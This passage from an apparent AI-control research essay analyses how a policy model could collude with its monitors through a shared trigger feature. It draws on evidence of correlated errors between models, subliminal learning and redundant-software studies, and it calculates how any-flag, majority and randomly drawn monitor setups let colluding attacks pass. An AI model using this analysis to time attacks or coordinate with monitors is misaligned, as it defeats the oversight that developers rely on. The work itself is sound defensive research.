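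When two models both got a question wrong, they were only modestly less likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from different developers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised this agreement rate by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. Models of average accuracy that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points.

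Accuracy mattered more on Helm. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their rate of agreement on questions they both missed was about 13.5 percentage points higher. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of such questions, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A developer who buys a monitor from another company may therefore not know how separate its training was from that of the developer's own model.

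Goel and colleagues also found that better models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. CAPA rose with accuracy, especially among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. This is a problem for defenders because the outside models most capable of checking a strong policy are also the most likely to share its mistakes.

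Similarity can also affect the detection rate d. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether the free-text answers of 39 models were correct, without showing them the solutions. Judges gave higher scores to models with which they had a higher CAPA, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). A judge that makes the same mistake as another model will mark the wrong answer as right. An outside monitor may therefore catch more of the policy's honest errors, but this benefit may not extend to attacks, because they are deliberate.

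### Newer models

More recent evidence gives little reason to think this has changed. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three models from different developers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. On 300 cases from a safety dataset, they were right only 71% of the time, and the correlation was 0.60.

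Suppose that two models read F as accurately as these judges compared answers in the 400 cases, that half of all inputs have F, and that errors are equally likely in both directions. If the models' errors were independent, c would be about 0.85. With an error correlation of 0.56, it would be about 0.94. The cautious policy in the earlier example needed 0.89, so the correlation would be enough to make its attack worthwhile.

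Among strong models, changing the developer made no clear difference in this experiment. The average error correlation was 0.42 for strong models from different developers and 0.40 for three Gemini models from Google. It fell to 0.07 when Hossain and colleagues paired a strong model with a small open-weight one (one whose developer publishes the numbers inside the network), but the small models were right only 66% of the time. Under the same assumptions as before, such a pair would have a c of about 0.65, and making the errors independent would lower this only to 0.63. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the small model's inaccuracy, which would also make it a poor monitor.

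Two other experiments had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared how models read texts and reports that the agreement score rose from 0.056 for two models from 2024 to 0.178 for two from 2026. The newer models in the sample were mostly closed and more of them were top models, so the rise may reflect capability rather than date.

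*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) comes closer to measuring how models read a feature. Four models answered yes or no to whether each of 300 writing systems had each of ten features. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of the 3,000 items. If their errors were independent and equally likely on every item, each model would have to be wrong nearly half the time to produce that many shared errors, which is about as bad as guessing. Some items may have been misleading to any reader, but a feature that misleads every model in the same way would still work well as a trigger for collusion.

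### Forecasting errors

The highest correlation comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from different developers (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for the probability of a "yes" outcome on 568 settled questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

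Much of this correlation may arise because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The outcome is the same for all three models, so it pushes their errors in the same direction whatever they predict. If half of the outcomes were "yes" and two forecasters chose their probabilities randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.86. The comparison with people is fair only if the human figures come from yes-or-no questions scored in the same way.

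A better sign of similarity is that all three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If two models from different developers also lean towards "yes" when they look for F, both will read it as present too often, which could keep c high despite their inaccuracy.

### Choosing a model that fails differently

Tieman and Markou asked whether the way models write can predict which pairs will fail together. They collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6. They compared all 703 pairs of models by how different their responses were in meaning and by how well the responses compressed together.

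The second comparison relies on the fact that a compression program shortens a text by exploiting repeated patterns. If two texts share patterns, compressing them together takes less space than compressing them separately. The normalised compression distance is

NCD = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)})/max{C(x), C(y)},

where C is the compressed length and xy is one text followed by the other. If each text compresses to 1,000 bytes and the two together to 1,600, the distance is 0.6. Tieman and Markou also scrambled the bytes of each response and removed the part of the distance that the scrambled versions could explain. What remains reflects the order of the text and not just which characters it contains.

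They compared these distances with correlated wrong-answer agreement on ten unrelated families of test questions. Each model answered every question five times. After controlling for accuracy and differences in meaning, pairs with a greater compression distance shared fewer failures. The rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was negative in all ten families. Difference in meaning had no clear relationship with shared failure when they controlled only for accuracy (−0.019). So a defender who picks a monitor because it expresses different ideas may gain little independence.

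Even the compression measure is a weak guide. A correlation of −0.216 accounts for less than 5% of the remaining variation in the pairs' rankings. Chance-corrected agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, so the least similar pairs still failed together more often than expected by chance. The result is also observational, because Tieman and Markou did not test whether selecting models by this distance makes a group more reliable. They did not measure how the models read features of an input.

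### From shared mistakes to shared readings

Two models with a low error correlation may still agree about F, because both may be right. In the earlier example of independent 1% errors, CAPA is zero even though c is 0.98. Benchmark questions are poor evidence about easily recognised features because benchmark designers usually try to make questions difficult, whereas colluders would benefit from an F that is easy to recognise.

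When readings are yes-or-no, two models that both misread an input necessarily give the same wrong answer, so the 42% and 60% that Kim and colleagues report have no direct equivalent. The important factors are whether the models misread the same inputs and which kind of error they make. According to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), a single agreement figure can hide error correlations that differ greatly between kinds of case.

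The same warning applies to c. Suppose a developer tests two pairs of models that misread 1% of inputs, using a test set in which half of the inputs have F. The models in one pair miss F on the same inputs but make unrelated false detections, while those in the other pair share false detections but make unrelated misses. Both pairs have an error correlation of about 0.5 in the test. But if only 1% of real inputs have F, c is about 0.5 for the pair that shares misses and above 0.99 for the pair that shares false detections. A developer therefore needs to measure errors separately on inputs with and without F, in roughly the proportions found in real use.

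Multiple-choice tests add their own distortion. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) compared 24 models and found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in their errors came from preferences for particular answer letters, though most of that pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Like the swapped letters in Hu's experiment, such a preference is weak evidence of how a model would read F.

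Errors may still matter on inputs where a model is confident. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes difficult science questions on which GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave the same wrong answer with high confidence. The comparison included only 12 questions that both got wrong, and the excess agreement was not statistically significant. If the pattern is real, it would help colluders. A policy can safely attack on an input that both models confidently misread in the same way, because it only needs the monitor to agree with it, even if both are wrong.

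Measuring errors also requires a correct answer, which a debatable feature may not have. A developer would then have to compare the two models' readings directly. Separately trained models could differ more on such features than on test questions, because developers train their models on different examples and to different standards. The experiments on shared errors can't show whether they do.

### Patterns that depend on shared weights

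Separate training may offer better protection against triggers that have no meaning outside a particular network. The evidence comes from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. The experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers.
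2. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining sequences, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favourite. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on about 25,800 number sequences from a teacher told to love cats. One student named the cat 87% of the time when they trained only a very small add-on to the network (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA), but only 3% of the time when they trained all of the network's weights. Nief and colleagues had found that medium-sized add-ons worked best and concluded that the effect was a by-product of LoRA. Feng and colleagues dispute this because, after tuning the learning rate for each size, they found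 that transfer became steadily stronger as the add-on got smaller. They also found that training all the weights can transfer the trait, but needs far more data.

Most experiments find that the effect is much weaker between different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three animal preferences did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), letter-counting skill passed between copies of a Qwen model through answers to ordinary instructions, but a Nemotron student trained on the same kind of answers reached 9.5% accuracy, versus 9.3% for a control student.

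*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) separated some of the meanings of "a different model" by using small Pythia models whose starting weights and order of training data could each be the same or different. The table shows how many students trained on a teacher's numbers preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student. It also shows the median rise in preference among those that did.

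| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect can therefore occur without shared weights, but they make it much stronger. Changing only the order of the training data reduced the median rise by more than four-fifths. If a trigger depended on similarly arbitrary patterns, a developer might disrupt it by retraining the monitor from the same starting point, without needing another company's model.

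The comparison with triggers has an important gap, because the students acquired the preference when training on the numbers changed their weights, not by recognising cats in the numbers as they read them. Subliminal learning shows that models with the same weights share hidden associations, but it is only a guess that those associations would also lead them to classify inputs alike.

Other results make the role of shared weights less clear. Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, not just the numbers it chose, and found no consistent advantage for pairs with the same base model. However, those probabilities include ones for animal names, and removing the names from the calculation greatly reduced the transfer in the versions they tested.

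Even copies of a model may fail to share such a pattern if their prompts differ. Nief and colleagues trained one Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% when the prompt called it Qwen. A policy and its monitor already have different instructions, so a trigger of this kind might be fragile even if both are the same model.

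### Features that most models learn

Ordinary features of a text are less likely to depend on one set of weights. Researchers have found that separately trained models often have similar internal representations, the patterns of numbers that a network computes from an input. Goel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues, which found that representations become more alike as models improve, even between image models and text models. Kim and colleagues cite two studies from 2025. Jha and colleagues translated one model's representations of text into another's, and Wolfram and Schein found that different networks have similar activity at similar depths. Kim and colleagues suggest that this convergence could explain why models share mistakes.

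Some experiments on subliminal learning are consistent with this. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary instructions in words, and its preference can pass to students from other model families. Feng and colleagues report that even after filtering, these answers often contain subtle traces of the preference that people and other models can identify. The preference passes between families when the text carries some of its meaning, but only weakly when the data are only numbers.

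If triggers behave the same way, the benefit of an outside monitor depends on what F is. A monitor with different weights may miss an arbitrary pattern that only copies of the policy associate with attacking. It would probably recognise a topic, a language or a common writing style about as well as the policy does, because training on large amounts of human text tends to teach any model those features.

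Models with similar representations can still disagree somewhat about which inputs have F, mainly on borderline inputs. A developer could measure this disagreement by having both models label the same realistic inputs for many ordinary features, then calculating c for each feature on the inputs where the policy is most confident. High values would be a warning, but low values would be weaker evidence of safety, since F may not be among the features tested and a colluding model might misreport its readings.

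## Using several monitors

A developer who can't find one monitor that reads F differently enough can have several monitors check the same work. How much this helps depends on how the developer uses their verdicts. A person could examine the work if any monitor flags it, or only if a majority do. The developer could instead run only one monitor, picked at random after the policy has acted.

Suppose there are three monitors, each with a c of 0.9, a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The table shows how often an attack gets past them, assuming that honest monitors miss attacks and raise false alarms independently.

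| Arrangement | Attack passes if monitors read F independently | Attack passes if their readings mostly coincide | Attack passes if no monitor colludes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1% |
| Any of three flags | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.001 | 3% |
| Majority of three flags | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.03% |
| One of three at random | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1% |

### Flagging if any monitor flags

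Under this rule, the policy is assured of success only if every monitor reads F as present. For k monitors with independent readings, the probability of this is c^k, or 0.73 for three monitors. The table gives 0.75 because honest monitors sometimes miss an attack.

Making a single monitor stricter couldn't achieve this. Even if it caught every attack that it inspected honestly, it would still let 90% through.

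Independent readings are unlikely, though, given how strongly errors correlate even between models from different developers. A simple way to allow for this is to suppose that with probability w all the monitors follow one common reading, and that otherwise they read independently. The chance that they all share the policy's reading is then

wc + (1 − w)c^k.

For w = 0.8, the case in the table's third column, this is 0.87. The term wc doesn't depend on k, so adding monitors can't bring the result below 0.72. Eight monitors with independent readings would deter even a policy that loses only as much from discovery as it gains from success, but a hundred would not be enough with w at 0.8.

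Three monitors may still deter the cautious policy from earlier sections, which needs a 90% chance of success. But the margin is small. If each monitor's c were 0.95, an attack would pass 93% of the time and the policy would go ahead.

Using several monitors causes more false alarms. If each of k monitors independently flags a harmless task with probability f, at least one flags it with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. When f is 1%, this is about 3% for three monitors and nearly 10% for ten. With three monitors, a person would have to examine about 30 of every 1,000 harmless tasks instead of 10. The number would be lower if the monitors tended to raise false alarms on the same tasks.

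### Majority voting

Majority voting looks attractive in ordinary tests. It almost eliminates false alarms, and three honest monitors catch 97% of attacks between them, compared with 90% for one. Against collusion, however, it is worse than a single monitor. Each monitor flags an attack with probability d(1 − c), or 0.09, and at least two of the three do so with probability

3(0.09)²(0.91) + (0.09)³ ≈ 0.023.

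About 98% of attacks therefore pass, and with five monitors more than 99% do. When most monitors are lenient, a majority vote overrules the one that inspected honestly. If the monitors read the trigger independently and the detection rate is 0.9, a majority vote catches more attacks than one monitor only if c is below 0.44. If F is rare, planted attacks would rarely reveal the problem, so a developer who relied on them might well choose the majority rule.

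Averaging suspicion scores has the same weakness. If one honest monitor gives an attack 0.9 and two lenient ones give it 0, the average is 0.3, which most developers would treat as safe. Using the highest score instead would keep the 0.9.

### Drawing a monitor at random

If the developer picks one monitor at random for each task, the policy's chance of getting an attack through is the average of its chances against the individual monitors. Flagging a task whenever any of the same monitors flags it is at least as safe, because an attack then has to get past all of them. With a random draw, however, the developer runs only one monitor per task, the false-alarm rate stays at 1%, and the policy doesn't know which monitor it will face.

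Suppose the three monitors have a c of 0.98, 0.9 and 0.6. The cautious policy would succeed against them 98%, 91% and 64% of the time, so if it could identify the monitor it faced, it would attack when facing either of the first two. If it can't, its chance of success is the average, 84%, and it never attacks.

Keeping the draw secret can also lead to more attacks. If the third monitor's c were 0.85, the average chance would be 92% and the policy would always attack, whereas a policy that knew the draw would not attack when it faced the third monitor.

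If the developer draws the monitor after the policy has acted, there is no record of the choice for the policy to find while it works. This holds even if the policy knows the full list of monitors and the odds of each. Hiding the list, the odds and the monitors' prompts makes collusion harder still, because the policy must then estimate c for monitors it can't identify. The developer should also withhold feedback on which monitor flagged which piece of work, because a policy that remembers this feedback could gradually work out the arrangement.

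How often the developer draws a monitor also matters. If one monitor from the example (with c at 0.98, 0.9 or 0.6) handles all of the policy's work, ten attacks in a row succeed with probability 0.41, mainly because the policy may have drawn the most lenient one. Drawing a new monitor for each task reduces this to 0.18.

As with randomly chosen prompts, choosing a monitor at random doesn't stop a policy that can predict how each monitor reads an input. Suppose the policy reads F as present in 50 tasks and each of three monitors agrees on 40 of them, independently of the others. If the policy knew which monitor it would face, it could attack safely on 40 tasks. If it doesn't know, it can still attack safely on the roughly 26 tasks where all three agree, even if the developer runs all three monitors. Random choice therefore removes about a third of the policy's opportunities without making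 the rest riskier.

### The experience with redundant software

Software engineers have studied a similar problem for decades. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on each input, and the majority output is used. Its supporters expected separately written programs to fail on different inputs. A monitor that reads F as present during an attack is the counterpart of a failed program.

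Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reports the best-known test. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the experimenters accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 outputs differed from that of a trusted reference program.

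The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. A common education didn't explain this, since every shared fault the experimenters had analysed involved programs from both universities.

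One shared fault shows why overall agreement is a poor guide here too. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, some programmers tested whether the angle between them was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did. The conditional agreement was 1 given that the second version failed, but 0.16 given that the first did.

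The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis and three of his former students disputed the result. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their objections at length. The critics argued that the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment had worked casually on a small problem with too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In the critics' own experiment, with six versions in six programming languages, only one pair of identical faults appeared among the 82 removed before acceptance.

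Knight and Leveson replied that faults don't have to be identical to make programs fail on the same input, and that the critics had never tested whether failures were independent. Their own versions also had lower failure rates than those the critics had published. They added that the critics' 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs, run by a team that included one of the critics, also found that failures weren't independent.

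The reply is one side's account, but it gives good reason not to assume independence by default. Knight and Leveson never claimed that redundancy is useless, and in their experiment it helped on average. The average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one version to 0.00004 for a majority vote of three. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity*, though, that some of the three-version systems were less reliable than some single versions.

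Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could justify assuming that failures are independent when the required failure rate is extremely low.

### Why separate development isn't enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never influence one another. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programs that fail on input x. Two programs drawn independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and averaging over inputs gives

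P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Failures are independent only if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally hard. In one of their examples, where a few inputs are assumed to be much harder than the rest, it takes 17 versions to reach a failure rate below one in a billion. Under the independence formula, five would be enough.

The same formula applies to monitors if θ(x) is the share of possible monitors that read F as present in an attack input x. In an earlier example, F was clearly present in 30 of the policy's 50 attack inputs and borderline in 20, and a monitor agreed with the policy on half of the borderline ones, so c was 0.8. If every input were equally clear, three independent monitors would all match the policy's reading with probability 0.51. With this mixture, the probability is 0.65, and adding monitors cannot reduce it below 0.6.

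Eckhardt and Lee also found that adding program versions can make a majority vote worse. This happens if there are inputs on which more than half of all possible programs fail, because a larger vote is then more likely to produce a wrong majority on those inputs. Collusion creates the same conditions, since most monitors are lenient on the inputs where the policy attacks.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs written by deliberately different methods. If methods A and B find different inputs hard, the formula becomes

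P(both fail) = (average of θ_A)(average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance can be negative, so the two programs may fail together less often than independent ones would. For example, if two monitors each disagree with the policy on a different 10 of its 50 attack inputs, both are lenient on the remaining 30, a share of 0.6, compared with 0.64 if their readings were independent.

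A developer could aim for this when relabelling a suspected feature. Suppose three monitors share one reading of F with a c of 0.95, and the developer trains each to read F as absent in 10% of the inputs where it used to read F as present. If the altered inputs overlap only by chance, all three still agree with the policy 69% of the time. If the developer prevents any overlap, the figure falls only slightly further, to 66.5%.

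How the developer combines the verdicts affects whether diversity helps. Littlewood and colleagues report that when a system needs only one of its versions to work, it is best, other things being equal, to use all the available methods and spread the versions evenly among them. This applies to a system that flags if any monitor flags, so five monitors built from three base models should be split two, two and one. No such rule exists for a two-out-of-three vote, and using different methods can even make the result worse. In the table above, too, a majority vote lets more attacks through when the monitors read F independently.

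Shared testing could undo some of this diversity. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. Training every monitor on the same planted attacks might likewise make the monitors more alike.

Running copies of one program on slightly different inputs takes less work. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment that reran some of the 27 launch programs on a slightly altered input after each failure. The chance that the program failed again ranged from zero to 99%, depending on the fault. Giving copies of one monitor slightly altered versions of a task might have similarly uneven effects.

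### Redundancy with language models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with language models that write and correct code. They tried 69 combinations of model, software tool and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. In a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs failed independently. Programs written in different languages and with different tools shared failures, many of which came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

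Voting still helped on average, but the benefit depended heavily on which three programs were in the group. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than a single program.

A larger experiment compared different ways of adding variety. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages with three prompting strategies. They measured how much of the possible benefit voting delivered:

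effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability)/(reliability if independent − average reliability).

The result was 0.43 for groups of three programs and 0.44 for groups of five. It fell below 0.3 when every program in a group came from the same model. Varying the model mattered much more than varying the programming language or the prompt. This suggests that a developer who wants monitors that read F differently would do better with several base models than with several prompts for one model, although shared coding failures are only indirect evidence of how models read F.

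### Average error and diversity

Replacing copies of the best model with different models usually means accepting weaker ones. The trade-off is easiest to see when a group averages its members' scores. Let y be the correct score, s_i each member's score and s̄ their average. Then

(s̄ − y)² = average of (s_i − y)² − average of (s_i − s̄)².

The group's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus their diversity. Suppose three monitors score an attack 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the correct score is 1. Their average squared error is 0.22 and their diversity is 0.06, so the group's squared error is 0.16. A more varied group is better only if its diversity rises by more than its members' average squared error.

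Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, prove related formulas for several other measures of error and conclude that developers should manage diversity instead of maximising it. Such a simple subtraction doesn't work for yes-or-no verdicts, where the effect of diversity depends on the distribution of correct answers. When monitors disagree, a majority vote may correct one monitor's mistake or overrule the only monitor that was right.

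This helps to explain why mixing language models sometimes gives poor results. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that merging several answers from the single best model beat merging answers from different models by 6.6% on a test of following instructions, and by 3.8% on average across other tests, including mathematics and general knowledge. Mixing models often lowered the average quality of the answers, although the paper also found cases where it could help.

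Nogueira and colleagues' result is consistent with this, because their effectiveness score measures how much of the available gain a group achieves. A mixed group can therefore score well and still be less reliable than copies of an excellent model.

Repeating the best monitor does very little to catch collusion. If three copies always read F the same way, flagging when any of them flags lowers an attack's chance of success only from 0.91 to 0.90. The objection to weaker monitors is also less serious under that rule, because a weak monitor can't cancel a strong one's flag. But a weak monitor does add false alarms, and a developer who can tolerate only a fixed number of them would have to make the strong monitor less sensitive.

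## Choosing a monitor that disagrees yet still detects attacks

A developer wants a monitor with low conditional agreement (c) and a high detection rate (d), but changes that lower c often lower d as well. How much detection is worth giving up depends on how many of the policy's attacks involve collusion.

Let q be the share of attacks that the policy makes because it reads F as present. The monitor catches each of these with probability d(1 − c) and each of the others with probability d. Overall, it catches a share

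qd(1 − c) + (1 − q)d = d(1 − qc).

The table applies this to three monitors with the same false-alarm rate. The values of c and d are invented.

| Monitor (invented example) | c | d | Caught at q = 0 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the policy | 0.98 | 0.90 | 90% | 72% | 46% | 11% |
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.85 | 0.88 | 88% | 73% | 51% | 21% |
| Weaker outside model | 0.50 | 0.60 | 60% | 54% | 45% | 33% |

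Two monitors catch the same share of attacks when d₁(1 − qc₁) = d₂(1 − qc₂), which gives

q = (d₁ − d₂)/(d₁c₁ − d₂c₂).

For the plain copy and the fine-tuned copy, this is 0.02/0.134, or about 0.15. For the fine-tuned copy and the outside model, it is 0.28/0.448, or about 0.63. The plain copy is therefore best when q is below about 0.15, the fine-tuned copy is best between about 0.15 and 0.63, and the outside model is best above that.

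The lower crossover depends on a difference of only two percentage points in d. It would be at 0.08 if the fine-tuned copy's detection rate were 0.89, and at 0.26 if the rate were 0.86. A test with 400 planted attacks has a margin of error of about three points, so it couldn't establish where the crossover lies. However, the developer risks little by choosing the fine-tuned copy, because its detection rate is two points lower than the plain copy's if there is no collusion and ten points higher if q is 0.9.

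### Why q is unknown

The developer sees only the attacks that someone catches, and collusion makes colluding attacks harder to catch. If the monitor is a copy of the policy and q is 0.9, colluding attacks make up only about 15% of those caught. A developer who doesn't know F can't tell these from other attacks. A developer who has never caught an attack has no data on q.

The choice of monitor can also change q. The cautious policy from earlier sections needs a 90% chance of success. Its colluding attacks would succeed 98% of the time against the plain copy, 87% against the fine-tuned copy and 70% against the outside model, so it would attack only if the monitor were the plain copy. The formula d(1 − qc) doesn't account for this deterrence because it measures only the share of attacks caught. It also doesn't account for the attacks that a weak monitor encourages. A bolder policy that needs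 only a 30% chance of success would attack without collusion if the monitor were the outside model, since that model misses 40% of attacks even when it isn't colluding.

A developer with no estimate of q could compare how far each monitor might fall short of the best of the three. At its least favourable value of q, the fine-tuned copy catches 17 percentage points fewer attacks than the best monitor, compared with 28 points fewer for the plain copy and 30 for the outside model, which favours the fine-tuned copy. A developer who assumes that every attack involves collusion would choose the outside model, because it would catch 30% of attacks, compared with 13% for the fine-tuned copy and 2% for the plain one.

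### Measuring c

A developer can estimate c for a candidate feature by having both models label the same tasks. Each model should label them in its usual role. For the monitor, this means having its normal instructions and seeing the policy's work, because both may affect how it reads the tasks.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when two clinicians interpret the same test. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) uses a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of babies' heart rates as normal or abnormal. The first calls six recordings abnormal, and the second calls the same six and three others abnormal, so they agree on 85% of the recordings. In this example, c would be 1 if the first obstetrician were the policy and 0.67 if the second were. A common measure called positive agreement, which divides the number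 of shared positives by the average number of positives, gives 0.80. That is too low for c in the first case and too high in the second.

Overall agreement is especially misleading for rare features. Suppose two models each read a feature as present in 1% of inputs, but their readings are unrelated. They agree on 98% of inputs, nearly always that the feature is absent, yet c is only 0.01. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

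κ = (A − E)/(1 − E),

where A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected if each model gave its answers at random, at its own usual rate. Here A and E are both 0.9802, so kappa is 0.

*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports a case in which language models judging the same answers had high overall agreement but low kappa, because one verdict was much more common than the other. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* calls this combination a paradox of kappa. For a trigger, however, the low kappa is more useful than the high overall agreement, because colluding models gain nothing by agreeing that F is absent.

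Kappa can still mislead a developer if the monitor is lenient. When both models read F as present in the same share a of inputs, κ = (c − a)/(1 − a), which is close to c when F is rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, switching to the lenient monitor raised c from 0.8 to 1 but lowered kappa from 0.79 to 0.46, so a developer tracking kappa would think the models had started to read F more differently.

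### How many inputs a test needs

Only the inputs that the policy reads as having the feature count towards c. To show with 95% confidence (one-sided) that a measured c lies below some limit, the developer needs about

n = 1.645² × c(1 − c)/(limit − c)²

such inputs. For a measured c of 0.5 and a limit of 0.6, this is about 70. If the feature is on one input in 1,000, the developer has to go through about 70,000 natural inputs to find them.

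Even this is optimistic, because the measured c will vary from test to test. If the true value is 0.5, about half of such tests will give a higher figure and fail to rule out 0.6. An 80% chance of ruling it out takes about 150 inputs with the feature, or 150,000 natural ones. The test also takes more inputs when c is close to the limit. The cautious policy needs a c of 0.89, and showing that a measured 0.85 is below this takes about 220 inputs with the feature.

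Most of the compute goes to running the policy, which has to read all 70,000 inputs, while the monitor reads only the 70 that the policy selects. A program that uses less compute could search for likely candidates first, but the developer shouldn't use the monitor for this. If the monitor picks the inputs, it has already read the feature as present in all of them, so c will be 1 whatever its true value.

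Writing inputs that have F would be quicker than finding them. Written examples are probably clearer than natural ones, so they would tend to overstate c for a policy that attacks on every input it reads as having F. They may estimate c more accurately for a cautious policy that attacks only on clear inputs.

### Measuring d at a fixed false-alarm rate

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) scores monitors on both misses and false alarms. Any monitor can raise its detection rate, d, by flagging more of everything, so the detection rates of two monitors are comparable only at the same false-alarm rate, f.

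In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), a guard model (a model trained to detect harmful content) caught 33.7% of failures at f = 0.5%, 38.8% at 1% and 44.1% at 2%. The choice of f can change which monitor looks better. At f = 0.5%, a group of guard models caught 34.0% of failures, slightly more than the single model, but the group caught slightly fewer at the two higher rates.

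To fix f, the developer needs a monitor that gives each piece of work a suspicion score. The developer runs it on a large set of harmless work, sets the threshold so that 1% of the scores exceed it, and then runs the planted attacks with the same threshold. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) used 10,000 harmless prompts for this step. A random sample of that size produces about 100 false alarms, which places the true rate between roughly 0.8% and 1.2%. A sample of 500 would produce only about five, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.3%.

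The harmless work also has to resemble what the monitor will see in use. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) found that a threshold set in the usual way caused more false alarms than intended on unfamiliar wording, where honest models looked more suspicious than expected. Setting the threshold on wording left out of the monitor's training largely fixed this, giving false-alarm rates of 1.0% for a 1% target and 5.6% for a 5% target. For a new task, resetting the threshold on honest work from that task was enough, and this requires no examples of collusion.

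The planted attacks matter as much as the harmless work. Karne tested monitors on harmful requests and found that they caught those the protected model would refuse 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as those it would answer. A monitor only makes a difference on the requests the model would answer. A test that uses crude attacks could overstate d in the same way, so the developer should base the planted attacks on what the policy can do and is likely to try.

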